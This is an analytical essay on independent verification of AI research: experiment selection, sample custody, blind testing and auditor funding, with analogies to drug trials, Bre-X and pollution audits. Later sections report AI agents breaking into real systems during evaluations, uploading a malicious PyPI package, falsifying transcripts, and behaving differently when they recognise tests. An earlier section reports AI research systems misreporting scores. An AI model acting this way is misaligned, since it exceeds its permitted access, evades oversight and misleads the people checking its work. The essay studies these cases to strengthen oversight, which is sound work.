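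## Who chooses the experiments

A locked scorer protects each score, but without independence of choice the agent still decides which scores to collect and which to publish.

Suppose that in the deception example, outsiders wrote the grader, the grader leaves refusals out of the count, and the agent has never seen the questions. The agent can still reach a wrong conclusion by choosing an unfair comparison. If it trains its own method for thirty minutes and the older method for ten, both scores will be correct, but the claim that the new method is better may be false.

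The agent can also choose when to stop. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the agent compares them after every batch of questions and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A single comparison would have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but with up to ten evenly spaced comparisons the chance is about 19 per cent. Choosing which results to report can raise the chance even more. If the agent runs 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one comes out significant, and the agent can leave the rest out of its report.

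In all these cases, a verifier who re-runs the reported experiment on the same questions will get the reported result.

### The best of 150 methods

Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods and reports the one with the best score. Each score is the method's true level plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, roughly what a 400-question test gives if the model deceives on 20 per cent of the questions.

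A single method has about a 1 in 215 chance of scoring more than 2.6 standard deviations above its true level. With 150 methods, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. On average, the best of the 150 scores 2.65 standard deviations above its true level, so it appears 5.3 points better than it is.

| Methods tried | Expected luck of the best one, in standard deviations | In points, if the noise is 2 points |
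|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

Chen and colleagues call their best-of-150 figures biased upwards for this reason. But subtracting the full 5.3 points would overcorrect if the search found real improvements. If the methods' true levels also vary, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner will appear about 11.9 points better than the average method, and about 9.5 of those points will be real. Methods scored on the same questions also share some of their luck, because an easy set of questions helps all of them without putting any one ahead. On the other hand, the table assumes that the agent doesn't use earlier scores to design later methods, and the error can be much larger if it does.

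The usual remedy is to freeze the winner and score it again on fresh questions. The luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over, so the 5.3-point inflation disappears on average. The new score is still noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the agent commits to one winner before re-scoring. If it re-scores ten equally good finalists and reports the best new score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average.

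Testing on new questions leaves several other problems in place. The one trained model being tested may be better just because of a lucky random starting point, and only training it again would show that the method is no better. An older method that had too little training will still do badly on the new questions. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, they can't show whether the method works anywhere else.

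### Drug trials that favour the sponsor

Drug companies design and pay for many of the trials that compare their products with those of competitors. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. The researchers masked the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials, and two physicians who didn't know the sponsors rated which drug each abstract favoured.

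The abstract favoured the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials, or 90 per cent. The share was almost the same among the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts. The two physicians always agreed on which drug an abstract favoured.

Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer paid. Sponsored trials might tend to succeed in general because companies pay to test drugs they have good reason to think are better, but that explains these opposite conclusions poorly.

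A trial's design can produce such results without anyone falsifying data. Risperidone, for example, seems to work best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and higher doses cause more movement disorders without helping patients more. Yet several trials allowed up to 12 milligrams. Patients in such a trial may have more side effects, which the researchers will record accurately. Heres and colleagues found several other such design choices, and an AI agent could make similar ones.

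| Choice | In the antipsychotic trials | In the deception example |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Limiting olanzapine to 15 milligrams a day, when 20 is the most effective dose | Training the older method with a poor setting |
| Timing | Raising the competitor's dose slowly in a short trial | Stopping before the older method has finished improving |
| Participants | Not excluding patients whom the competitor's drug had already failed to help | Starting from a model on which the older method is known to fail |
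| Endpoint | Calling a drug equivalent if it achieves just over 60 per cent of the competitor's effect | Calling two models equally honest if their scores are within 10 points |
| Number of tests | Running many cognitive tests without adjusting for chance findings | Running 20 benchmarks and treating each as if it were the only one |

The choice of comparator matters too. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* mentions evidence that some newer drugs may have looked better than older ones partly because the trials used an unsuitable older drug or gave the wrong dose.

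Heres and colleagues describe most of the biases as subtle and say they have no proof that these choices influenced the results. The two reviewers who looked for bias also knew who had sponsored each trial.

The meta-analysis combined 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants and used an outcome chosen in advance, the change in total score on a standard symptom scale. With the outcome fixed, sponsorship had a significant effect on the comparison of only one pair of drugs, clozapine and risperidone. In two trials sponsored by the manufacturer of aripiprazole, olanzapine did better than aripiprazole. The two reviews cover different sets of trials, but together they suggest that much of the sponsors' advantage came from what the abstracts emphasised, and that the underlying numbers were fairly sound.

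Fixing the outcome afterwards can't correct a bad dose, though. Most of the clozapine trials in the meta-analysis used low doses, and clozapine was no better than risperidone overall. In the two trials with average doses above 400 milligrams a day, clozapine was 6.6 points better. Ziprasidone's manufacturer sponsored the only trial that compared amisulpride with a full dose of ziprasidone, and patients on amisulpride got just 100 to 200 milligrams. The published report also left out one of the main groups of symptoms.

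The pattern extends well beyond antipsychotics. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a systematic review published by Cochrane. According to TranspariMED (2017), it covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were about 30 per cent more likely to favour the sponsor, according to the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, in the Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017). The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, though only six papers measured this.

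Lundh and colleagues found that standard assessments of the risk of bias couldn't explain the difference. These assessments cover things like randomisation and blinding, so a trial can pass them and still compare a good dose of one drug with a bad dose of another. Sponsors both choose the experiments and have money at stake, and this evidence doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't provide a correction that could be applied to AI research.

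### What agents chose when given an open question

An agent with no stake in the result can also choose experiments badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review what the agents wrote. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments.

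The first question was whether a language model's "persona" can be split into traits that can be adjusted separately by changing the model's weights. The agent chose formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical as its five traits. It trained models on small sets of text typical of each trait, then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a fixed list. The reviewer, David Africa, thought this measure might be circular, since training on cheerful text makes cheerful words more likely whether or not the model's character has changed. He also found no principled reason for the choice of traits, and noted that the results did not hold when the agent increased the number of traits from five to ten. He scored the paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

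The second question was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat existing methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had also tested mostly on data changes it created artificially. Its alternative alarm scored 0.76 on these but 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6.

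Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would select results to look good. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when small tests failed. One agent abandoned all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and did not change course again, though about 110 hours remained.

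Giving up too early is also a kind of selection. If a small test detects a real effect only a third of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will throw away two-thirds of its good ideas. Its report will be honest but too pessimistic, so monitoring for cheating wouldn't help.

The agents got criticism that might have helped from a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished drafts and never recommended acceptance. It described the five traits as "the friendliest possible case", much as Africa did. The agent that had picked the traits ran stronger follow-up experiments after its first rejection. But both agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight.

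Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, though that agent did find and use a dataset with real changes.

### An audit on which its authors' system does best

Audit designers also make choices. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents both an automated researcher and an audit for papers by such systems. The team had five systems, including its own, write 15 papers each on computer-systems problems, then checked four things.

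| System | Reported score reproduced | Code broke the task's rules | Invented references | Paper described the actual code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

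ScientistOne came first or joint first on every check. This is unsurprising, because Meng and colleagues designed it to meet the standard behind the audit, and it checks a paper's numbers, references and methods against their sources before finishing the paper. The researchers also adapted the other four systems to tasks those systems weren't built for. They were fairly generous, allowing extra time and retries after crashes, but they warn that AI Scientist-v2 fitted the tasks badly and that readers should leave it out of the comparison on two of the four checks.

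ScientistOne's record of no rule violations also depends on how Meng and colleagues counted them. Five AI judges read each program, and a violation counted only if a majority flagged it. Programs from three systems used the same trick, rearranging a table's columns in a way the scorer didn't detect. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's program, two judges flagged DeepScientist's, and only one flagged ScientistOne's. If the trick counted wherever it occurred, each of these systems would have one violation.

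These objections weaken the ranking much more than they weaken the individual findings. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a failure no matter who finds it, and human reviewers confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged. Meng and colleagues say the audit certainly missed some failures, so the true rates are probably higher.

Several of the confirmed failures came from choosing what to report. In four of AI Scientist-v2's papers, the system submitted code from one experiment, but its writing stage reported the score from another. One paper reported 25.39, a real score from another variant of the program, when the submitted code scored 22.79. One of the four papers reported a score that was too low, so some of this may have been carelessness.

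The audit doesn't check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results, and one conclusion in the ScientistOne paper itself does not. The paper claims that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but its results table shows that three of the five systems did worse than the experts at reducing the cost of moving data between cloud services.

### Setting, sampling and disclosing

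The most direct remedy is for the verifier to choose the deciding experiments. The agent first freezes its method, and the verifier then chooses the tasks, the comparator, the outcome and the number of runs. Suppose a method works on only 5 of 20 suitable datasets. An agent that picks its own three datasets can report success on all of them, but if the verifier picks three at random, the chance of that result is below 1 per cent. Africa asked for something similar in his review when he wondered whether the results would hold for randomly sampled or adversarially chosen traits. Adversarial choices expose weaknesses faster, but estimating how often the method works requires random ones.

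Choosing experiments takes expertise, and an outsider's choices aren't automatically fair. The US government funded CATIE, a large comparison of antipsychotics, but MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that some critics still attributed olanzapine's better results to its higher dosing and thought quetiapine and ziprasidone were underdosed.

Auditing a random selection of claims takes less work. If a report makes 40 checkable claims and 4 are wrong, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. If the agent picks the 10, the chance may be zero. The auditor should draw the sample only after the agent has frozen the report, because otherwise the agent could take care over just those claims. A sample of 10 would catch a single wrong claim only a quarter of the time, so the auditor should always check the headline claim. Random audits can't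 find what the report leaves out unless the auditor also samples from the record of all the agent's runs.

A third option is to disclose every run, so that readers can see that a result is the best of 150 and discount it. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about AI-written papers that pass peer review, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If a paper has a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, three similar papers have a 66 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. An automated reviewer gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 4.5 out of 10, but the average was 6.6 when Meng and colleagues counted only the best of three papers for each task. They published both figures, so readers can see how much the selection raised the score.

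Disclosure is easy for an agent, which can log everything it does, but someone else has to keep the log, or the agent could leave runs out. Rules alone may not be enough. Cochrane reviewers found, as TranspariMED notes, that medical journals often fail to enforce their requirement to disclose the sponsor's role. Disclosure also doesn't fix a badly chosen experiment. Nguyen praised the paper he reviewed for its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations, but still gave it the lowest possible score.

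For most research by AI agents, full disclosure and random audits seem worth making routine. Experiments chosen by the verifier are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for claims that other people will rely on.

### When the producer knows best

The AI system that produced the research may be able to choose more informative experiments than any outsider, because it has worked on the problem longer and has more information about the settings its method needs. A verifier without that information could train the method with the wrong settings and reject it even though it works.

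The drug trials give this objection some support. Risperidone's manufacturer, which had an interest in the drug's success, tested it at 2 to 6 milligrams a day, a more sensible dose than the higher ones its competitors consistently used. But the same knowledge of dosing would help a company choose a bad dose for a competitor's drug.

It therefore makes sense to divide the choices. The producer can set the conditions for its own method, and someone who knows the older method can set them for that method. The verifier chooses the tasks, the outcome to measure, and the number of runs. If the producer thinks an experiment is unfair, it should say so before seeing the result, because an objection raised after a failure is much less convincing.

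The objection is also weaker for current agents than it would be for an experienced scientist. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents mainly made mistakes in choosing how to test those hypotheses and in interpreting the results. The study used mid-2026 models on two questions, and better agents may well choose better experiments.

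The agent can still explore freely, since the verifier only needs to control the few experiments that decide the claim. The agent can also propose some of those experiments. For instance, if it suspects that its training method will fail in long conversations, it can suggest a test that the verifier might never have thought of.

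## Third-party assays and control of the sample

A verifier that chooses all the experiments still lacks independence of material if it has to run them on a model that the producer supplies.

Suppose that in the deception example, the trained model gives deceptive answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, or 20 per cent. The agent leaves out 100 of the deceptive answers and sends the remaining 900 transcripts to three outside firms. The firms are honest and competent, and each applies its own grader, but they all find 100 deceptive answers in 900, or 11 per cent.

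Mining companies face the same problem when they test rock for metal. They drill out long cylinders, called cores, and send pieces to an outside laboratory for assay, a chemical measurement of their metal content. The laboratory may have no stake in the result, but it did not collect the sample.

### Bre-X

In 1993, Bre-X Minerals, a small Calgary company, began exploring Busang, a jungle site in Indonesian Borneo. By early 1997, it claimed the site held 889 million tonnes of rock with 2.5 grams of gold per tonne, or about 2,200 tonnes of gold.

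According to The Northern Miner's *Bre-X’s credibility undermined as suspicions mount*, Bre-X's staff kept a 20-centimetre piece from every 2 metres of core and crushed the rest on site, under the company's own site manager. The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X* reports that the samples then waited in a warehouse in Samarinda, often for weeks or months, before a truck took them to Indo Assay, an independent laboratory in Balikpapan.

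Someone added gold to the samples along the way. A 13-kilogram sample needs only 32.5 milligrams of gold to measure 2.5 grams per tonne, so one troy ounce is enough for about 950 samples. The Northern Miner thought the gold would have been easiest to add at the crushing stage. Strathcona Mineral Services, the consulting firm that later audited the project, suspected that it was added in a hidden workshop along the route, probably in Samarinda. According to UBC Wiki, a university course site and a weak source, the project manager, Michael de Guzman, first used gold filed from his wedding ring and later bought $61,000 of panned gold from local people. Strathcona's report left open who was responsible.

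Indo Assay accurately measured the samples it received. Each assay used a 750-gram portion of crushed rock. Other laboratories that checked the results got consistent figures because the gold was mixed through the sample before anyone took a portion.

Single portions did not always agree so well. Business Standard reports that repeated assays of the same sample gave poor results, and that the samples contained unusual amounts of coarse gold. Coarse gold makes small portions unreliable. If a 30-gram portion contains four grains of gold on average, chance makes the number vary by about 1/√4, or 50 per cent. A 750-gram portion would contain about 100 grains, and the number would vary by about 10 per cent. This was a good reason to use large portions, but the company's defenders also used it to justify crushing nearly all the core. The Northern Miner calculated that half of each core would have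 supplied nine 750-gram portions, which would have left the other half for somebody else to test.

Repeated assays could never have exposed the fraud, because

measured gold = gold in the rock + gold added + measurement error

and sending one sample to more laboratories averages out only the last term.

Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company considering joining the project, drilled seven holes of its own in early 1997, the first four about 1.5 metres from Bre-X's. It found an average of 0.06 grams of gold per tonne or less over stretches where Bre-X had reported 1.3 to 5.7. The uneven distribution of gold could hardly explain why Bre-X's results were always higher, and by more than twentyfold. Even so, one analyst suggested that Freeport might have sampled its cores incorrectly, and another that it should have asked Bre-X for advice on assaying.

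Bre-X then hired Strathcona, which at first thought tainted samples "most unlikely" because there were so many of them (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Bre-X Collapses*). Strathcona drilled six holes beside Bre-X's, copied the earlier procedures closely, guarded the samples against tampering, and sawed the cores in half. From 1,470 metres of core (The Northern Miner, *Busang audit expected May 5*), it picked 175 samples that should have been rich in gold according to Bre-X's results. Three laboratories assayed them, and the highest reading was 0.3 grams per tonne. Strathcona concluded that the tampering was unprecedented in the history of mining (CNNfn, 1997).

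Indo Assay, one of the three laboratories, had found plenty of gold in the rock that Bre-X supplied but found almost none in the rock that Strathcona supplied. Strathcona was not financially independent, since Bre-X was paying for the audit, but it exposed the fraud because its samples were independent of Bre-X.

An independent measurement of a supplied sample verifies only that sample, though a different examination can sometimes reveal more about where it came from. In July 1996 the consulting firm Normet told Bre-X that the gold grains in its samples were mostly rounded, which is typical of gold worn down in a river. An assay doesn't show the shape of the grains because it measures only the amount of gold.

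### Controls on the sample and the measurement

Mining companies use several controls to guard against bad samples and bad measurements, and each has a counterpart in AI research.

| Control | Use in mining | Counterpart for the deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Records who held each sample, when, and under what seal | A record of every account that could change the model or transcripts |
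| Blank | Rock with no gold, to detect contamination | Transcripts known to contain no deception |
| Certified standard | Material of known grade, to test accuracy | A model built to deceive on 30 per cent of questions |
| Duplicate | A second portion of the same sample, to measure how far results vary | The same transcripts again under new names |
| Umpire assay | A third laboratory's measurement of a sealed portion, when buyer and seller disagree | A third verifier's test of a sealed copy of the model |

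The company mixes blanks, standards and duplicates with the real samples and gives them ordinary labels, so the labels don't show the lab which samples are controls. Calibration of model-written tests differs because the verifier's author knows which cases are for calibration.

A control can detect only what happens after it is added. A blank added to the Bre-X samples at the laboratory would have come back clean, because the salting was already over. If an outsider had added it at the drill site, disguised as ordinary core, whoever added the gold would probably have salted it too, though someone who knew which sample was the blank could have left it alone. Similarly, in AI research, giving a fake transcript directly to the grader tests the grader, but not whether the agent removed transcripts earlier.

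An umpire assay is possible only if some of the original sample remains. Bre-X had crushed most of its drill core, and an AI developer can just as easily delete a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. If someone other than the developer held a sealed copy, a third verifier could use it to settle a later dispute.

Canada responded to Bre-X with National Instrument 43-101, a disclosure rule in force since 2001. A company that publishes technical claims about a mineral property must base them on the work of a "qualified person", an experienced engineer or geoscientist who answers to a professional body. The company must disclose whether and how such a person verified the data, which laboratory did the assays, and any connection it has to that laboratory. Its technical reports must describe how it kept the samples secure. For some reports, including many first resource estimates, the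 qualified person must be independent of the company. *Project Evaluation Due Diligence* (1997) examined the Busang case using the Australasian mining industry's codes for reporting and valuation.

The Canadian disclosure rule lets a reader see how far the evidence depends on the company, without requiring an outsider to drill again each time, which would be very expensive. AI developers could make a similar disclosure with each safety claim, covering who supplied the model and transcripts, who selected them, and what the verifier asked for and did not get.

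### Samples that laboratories recognise

A laboratory may take special care with a sample it knows is a test. In a blind test, the sample looks like any other customer's. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent portions of the same blood to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly as test samples and disguised as patient specimens. By the official standard, 4.5 per cent of the open results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7 per cent of the blind ones. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed the open tests but failed the blind ones. About 60 per cent of laboratories seemed to make a special effort with open samples, though Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter clinically.

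The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a smaller pilot with household dust and paint. In EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), twelve laboratory clients put test samples into their normal batches. All ten laboratories had recently passed an open test on the same material, but 29 of the 257 blind results (about 11 per cent) fell outside the accepted range. For each type of sample, three or four laboratories accounted for all the failures. Even without the extreme values, the blind dust results varied about twice as much as those in the open test, but their averages stayed close to the target, so they were not biased in one direction.

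Disguising test samples as real ones takes effort. The test paint was ground more finely than chips from a wall, so the EPA told clients to describe it as paint removed from brick or concrete, or as dust contaminated by paint. The EPA left soil out of the study because the 1-gram test portions would have been easy to tell from real soil samples, which weigh 5 to 10 grams.

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how laboratories do better on samples they recognise as tests. Some analyse the sample several times and report the average, although they usually analyse a customer's sample only once. Averaging four independent analyses halves the random error. Anecdotally, some also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments. An AI developer does much the same if it lets a model attempt each benchmark question ten times and submits the most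 common answer, even though its users will get only one attempt.

Forensic laboratories have similar worries. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests may inflate accuracy rates and that the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind testing in 2009. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center plants invented cases in its real casework. The cases imitate normal evidence submissions, so they test the whole process, not only the analyst's skill.

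### Who supplies the checkpoint and the logs

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to an unusually detailed outside investigation, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and supplied most of the material (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, it provided an overlapping set of 1,196, found by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the attack was planned.

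The investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it because many had pieces missing.

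This was a good check because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. But it could not reveal an agent that never wrote to the board, and OpenAI had supplied both records. METR saw no sign of redaction, but relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. The agents had also falsified parts of some transcripts, so a company can hand over everything it has and still supply an inaccurate record. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95 per cent of the activity. Like the laboratories that tested Bre-X's crushed rock, they could examine only what the company supplied and could not collect their own sample.

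A verifier that receives a checkpoint still needs to know that it is the right one. A cryptographic hash can help, because this short fingerprint of a file changes if anyone alters even one digit. If the training system sends the hash to an outsider when training ends, the verifier can later hash the checkpoint it received and compare the two to detect a substitution. A match shows that the file is the same, but not that it produced the published score. The verifier can check the score by re-running part of the evaluation. It can check that customers use the same model by sending identical prompts to the checkpoint and the public service and comparing the answers.

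The main worry with logs is missing entries. In the deception example, the three firms would have noticed the gap if the transcripts had been numbered and the firms had known there were 1,000 questions. A stronger method is to include in each log entry the hash of the previous entry, so that a later deletion breaks the chain. Whoever keeps the log could still rebuild the whole chain after a deletion, so an outsider has to receive the latest hash regularly.

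A chain of hashes can't reveal a run that nobody logged. To detect one, the verifier needs a record that the producer doesn't write, such as the bill for computing time. If the logs account for 8,000 processor-hours and the bill shows 10,000, a fifth of the billed time is unexplained.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's search missed

Records can also be incomplete without anyone hiding anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the scan relied on AI agents to find the relevant material.

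In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so even a perfect review of them would have missed it.

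Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, as Stan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

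Finding the four again is some reassurance, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search. In October, Anthropic reported further behaviour it had found by reviewing transcripts. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* mentions a false tip about a homicide and attempts to get into US government sites. Anthropic may well regard these as less serious, so they don't necessarily contradict its September finding, but the number of incidents found depends on what reviewers look for.

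Planted incidents would give a better estimate of what such a search misses. Suppose an outsider writes 60 realistic transcripts of fake incidents and places them at random in the company's storage before the search begins. If the search overlooks 5 per cent of the storage, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one planted transcript is in the part it overlooks. Adding the 60 to the 141,000 transcripts already selected would test only how well the reviewer recognises incidents. The fake incidents should also vary, because a search that finds obvious break-ins may miss a quiet request for an access token.

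METR has since moved closer to collecting its own samples. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents covers interviews with employees and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers now have employee-level access to internal systems. An investigator who can search the stored data directly doesn't have to rely on the company's selection, although the company still decides what to keep.

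### Models that recognise an evaluation

A model, unlike a rock sample, might behave differently because it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. The benchmark uses transcripts from current safety evaluations and from ordinary use to measure how reliably each model recognises an evaluation and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. Easily recognised tests are also the EPA's problem with finely ground paint.

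A laboratory that recognises a test sample usually looks better than it is, but a model that recognises a test can also look worse. It might behave well because it expects an evaluator to read its answers, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 treated the real world as a test. According to the evaluation's instructions, the model had no internet access, but it got onto the real internet and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison somewhat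 exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original model often didn't address the question.

A model's statements about whether it is in a test are also a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at around 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live and on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

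When asked whether it might be causing real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers. That share rose to 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

Newer models are hard to judge for the same reason. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent figure overstates the danger if they would hold back on a real system, but it may not if they would mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

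A verifier can estimate the effect of recognition as Parsons and colleagues did, by giving the same material openly and blind. For the deception claim, it could ask 500 questions in the usual evaluation format and 500 similar ones in what look like ordinary conversations. If the model deceives on 20 per cent of the first set and 28 per cent of the second, the difference is 8 percentage points, give or take about 5. The change of format could also affect the answers, so the verifier should check that the model recognises the first set more often than the second.

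## Who appoints and pays the verifier

Strathcona lacked independence of interest when it exposed Bre-X, because Bre-X had hired it and was paying its fees. In AI research, the party under judgement is usually the company that developed the AI system. That company, rather than the agent itself, can hire auditors, and it may have a product to sell.

The choice of verifier can bias a verdict even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a developer wants an outside figure for the deception claim, and three firms would measure deception rates of 14, 20 and 26 per cent on the same trained model because they grade borderline answers differently. A developer that knows how each firm grades hires the first and advertises 14 per cent. If someone else picked the firm at random, the figure would average 20 per cent.

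Being paid by the client gives a verifying firm a financial reason to lie. Suppose the client's claim is false. If the firm says so, it has a 60 per cent chance of losing $500,000 of future work, an expected loss of $300,000. If it passes the claim, it has a 5 per cent chance of being found out and losing $2 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Passing the claim is cheaper, so firms that refuse to pass false claims will tend to lose clients to firms that are willing to.

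### Three conditions in IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012, the software verification standard that Ghanem criticises, divides independence into three kinds.

| Kind | What the standard requires | In the deception example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifiers did not develop the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem | The firm's staff did not work on the agent, and they decide for themselves what counts as deception |
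| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and reports without the developer's approval | The firm picks the tests and publishes what it finds |
| Financial | An organisation outside the developer controls the verification budget | The developer can't end the audit by cutting its funds |

None of these conditions rules out the shared model that Ghanem objects to. The standard does partly address the problem, since verifiers are supposed to use their own analysis tools or test any they share with the developer for errors that could hide other errors. But a firm with its own contract and prompts could easily regard a licensed model as its own tool. It would be better to treat the model as shared and measure which of the agent's mistakes it misses.

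### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay a verifier comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting plants in Gujarat already had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the regulator had approved. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

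The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, part of an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

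Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors.

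The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. The regulator mainly punished extreme violations, so the worst polluters faced the greatest risk of punishment from an accurate report.

The experiment made the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. In the invented example above, random assignment would remove the $300,000 penalty for honesty, since the developer could no longer switch to another auditor. Back-checks that exposed 20 per cent of false passes would raise the expected cost of lying to $400,000. With these numbers, either change would be enough to make honesty pay better than lying, but real auditors may need both.

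### What AI research could copy

A central pool would be fairly easy to set up. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term, as CNBC reported in October 2026. Money for a pool is also available. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which for Anthropic alone is an average of at least $200 million a year.

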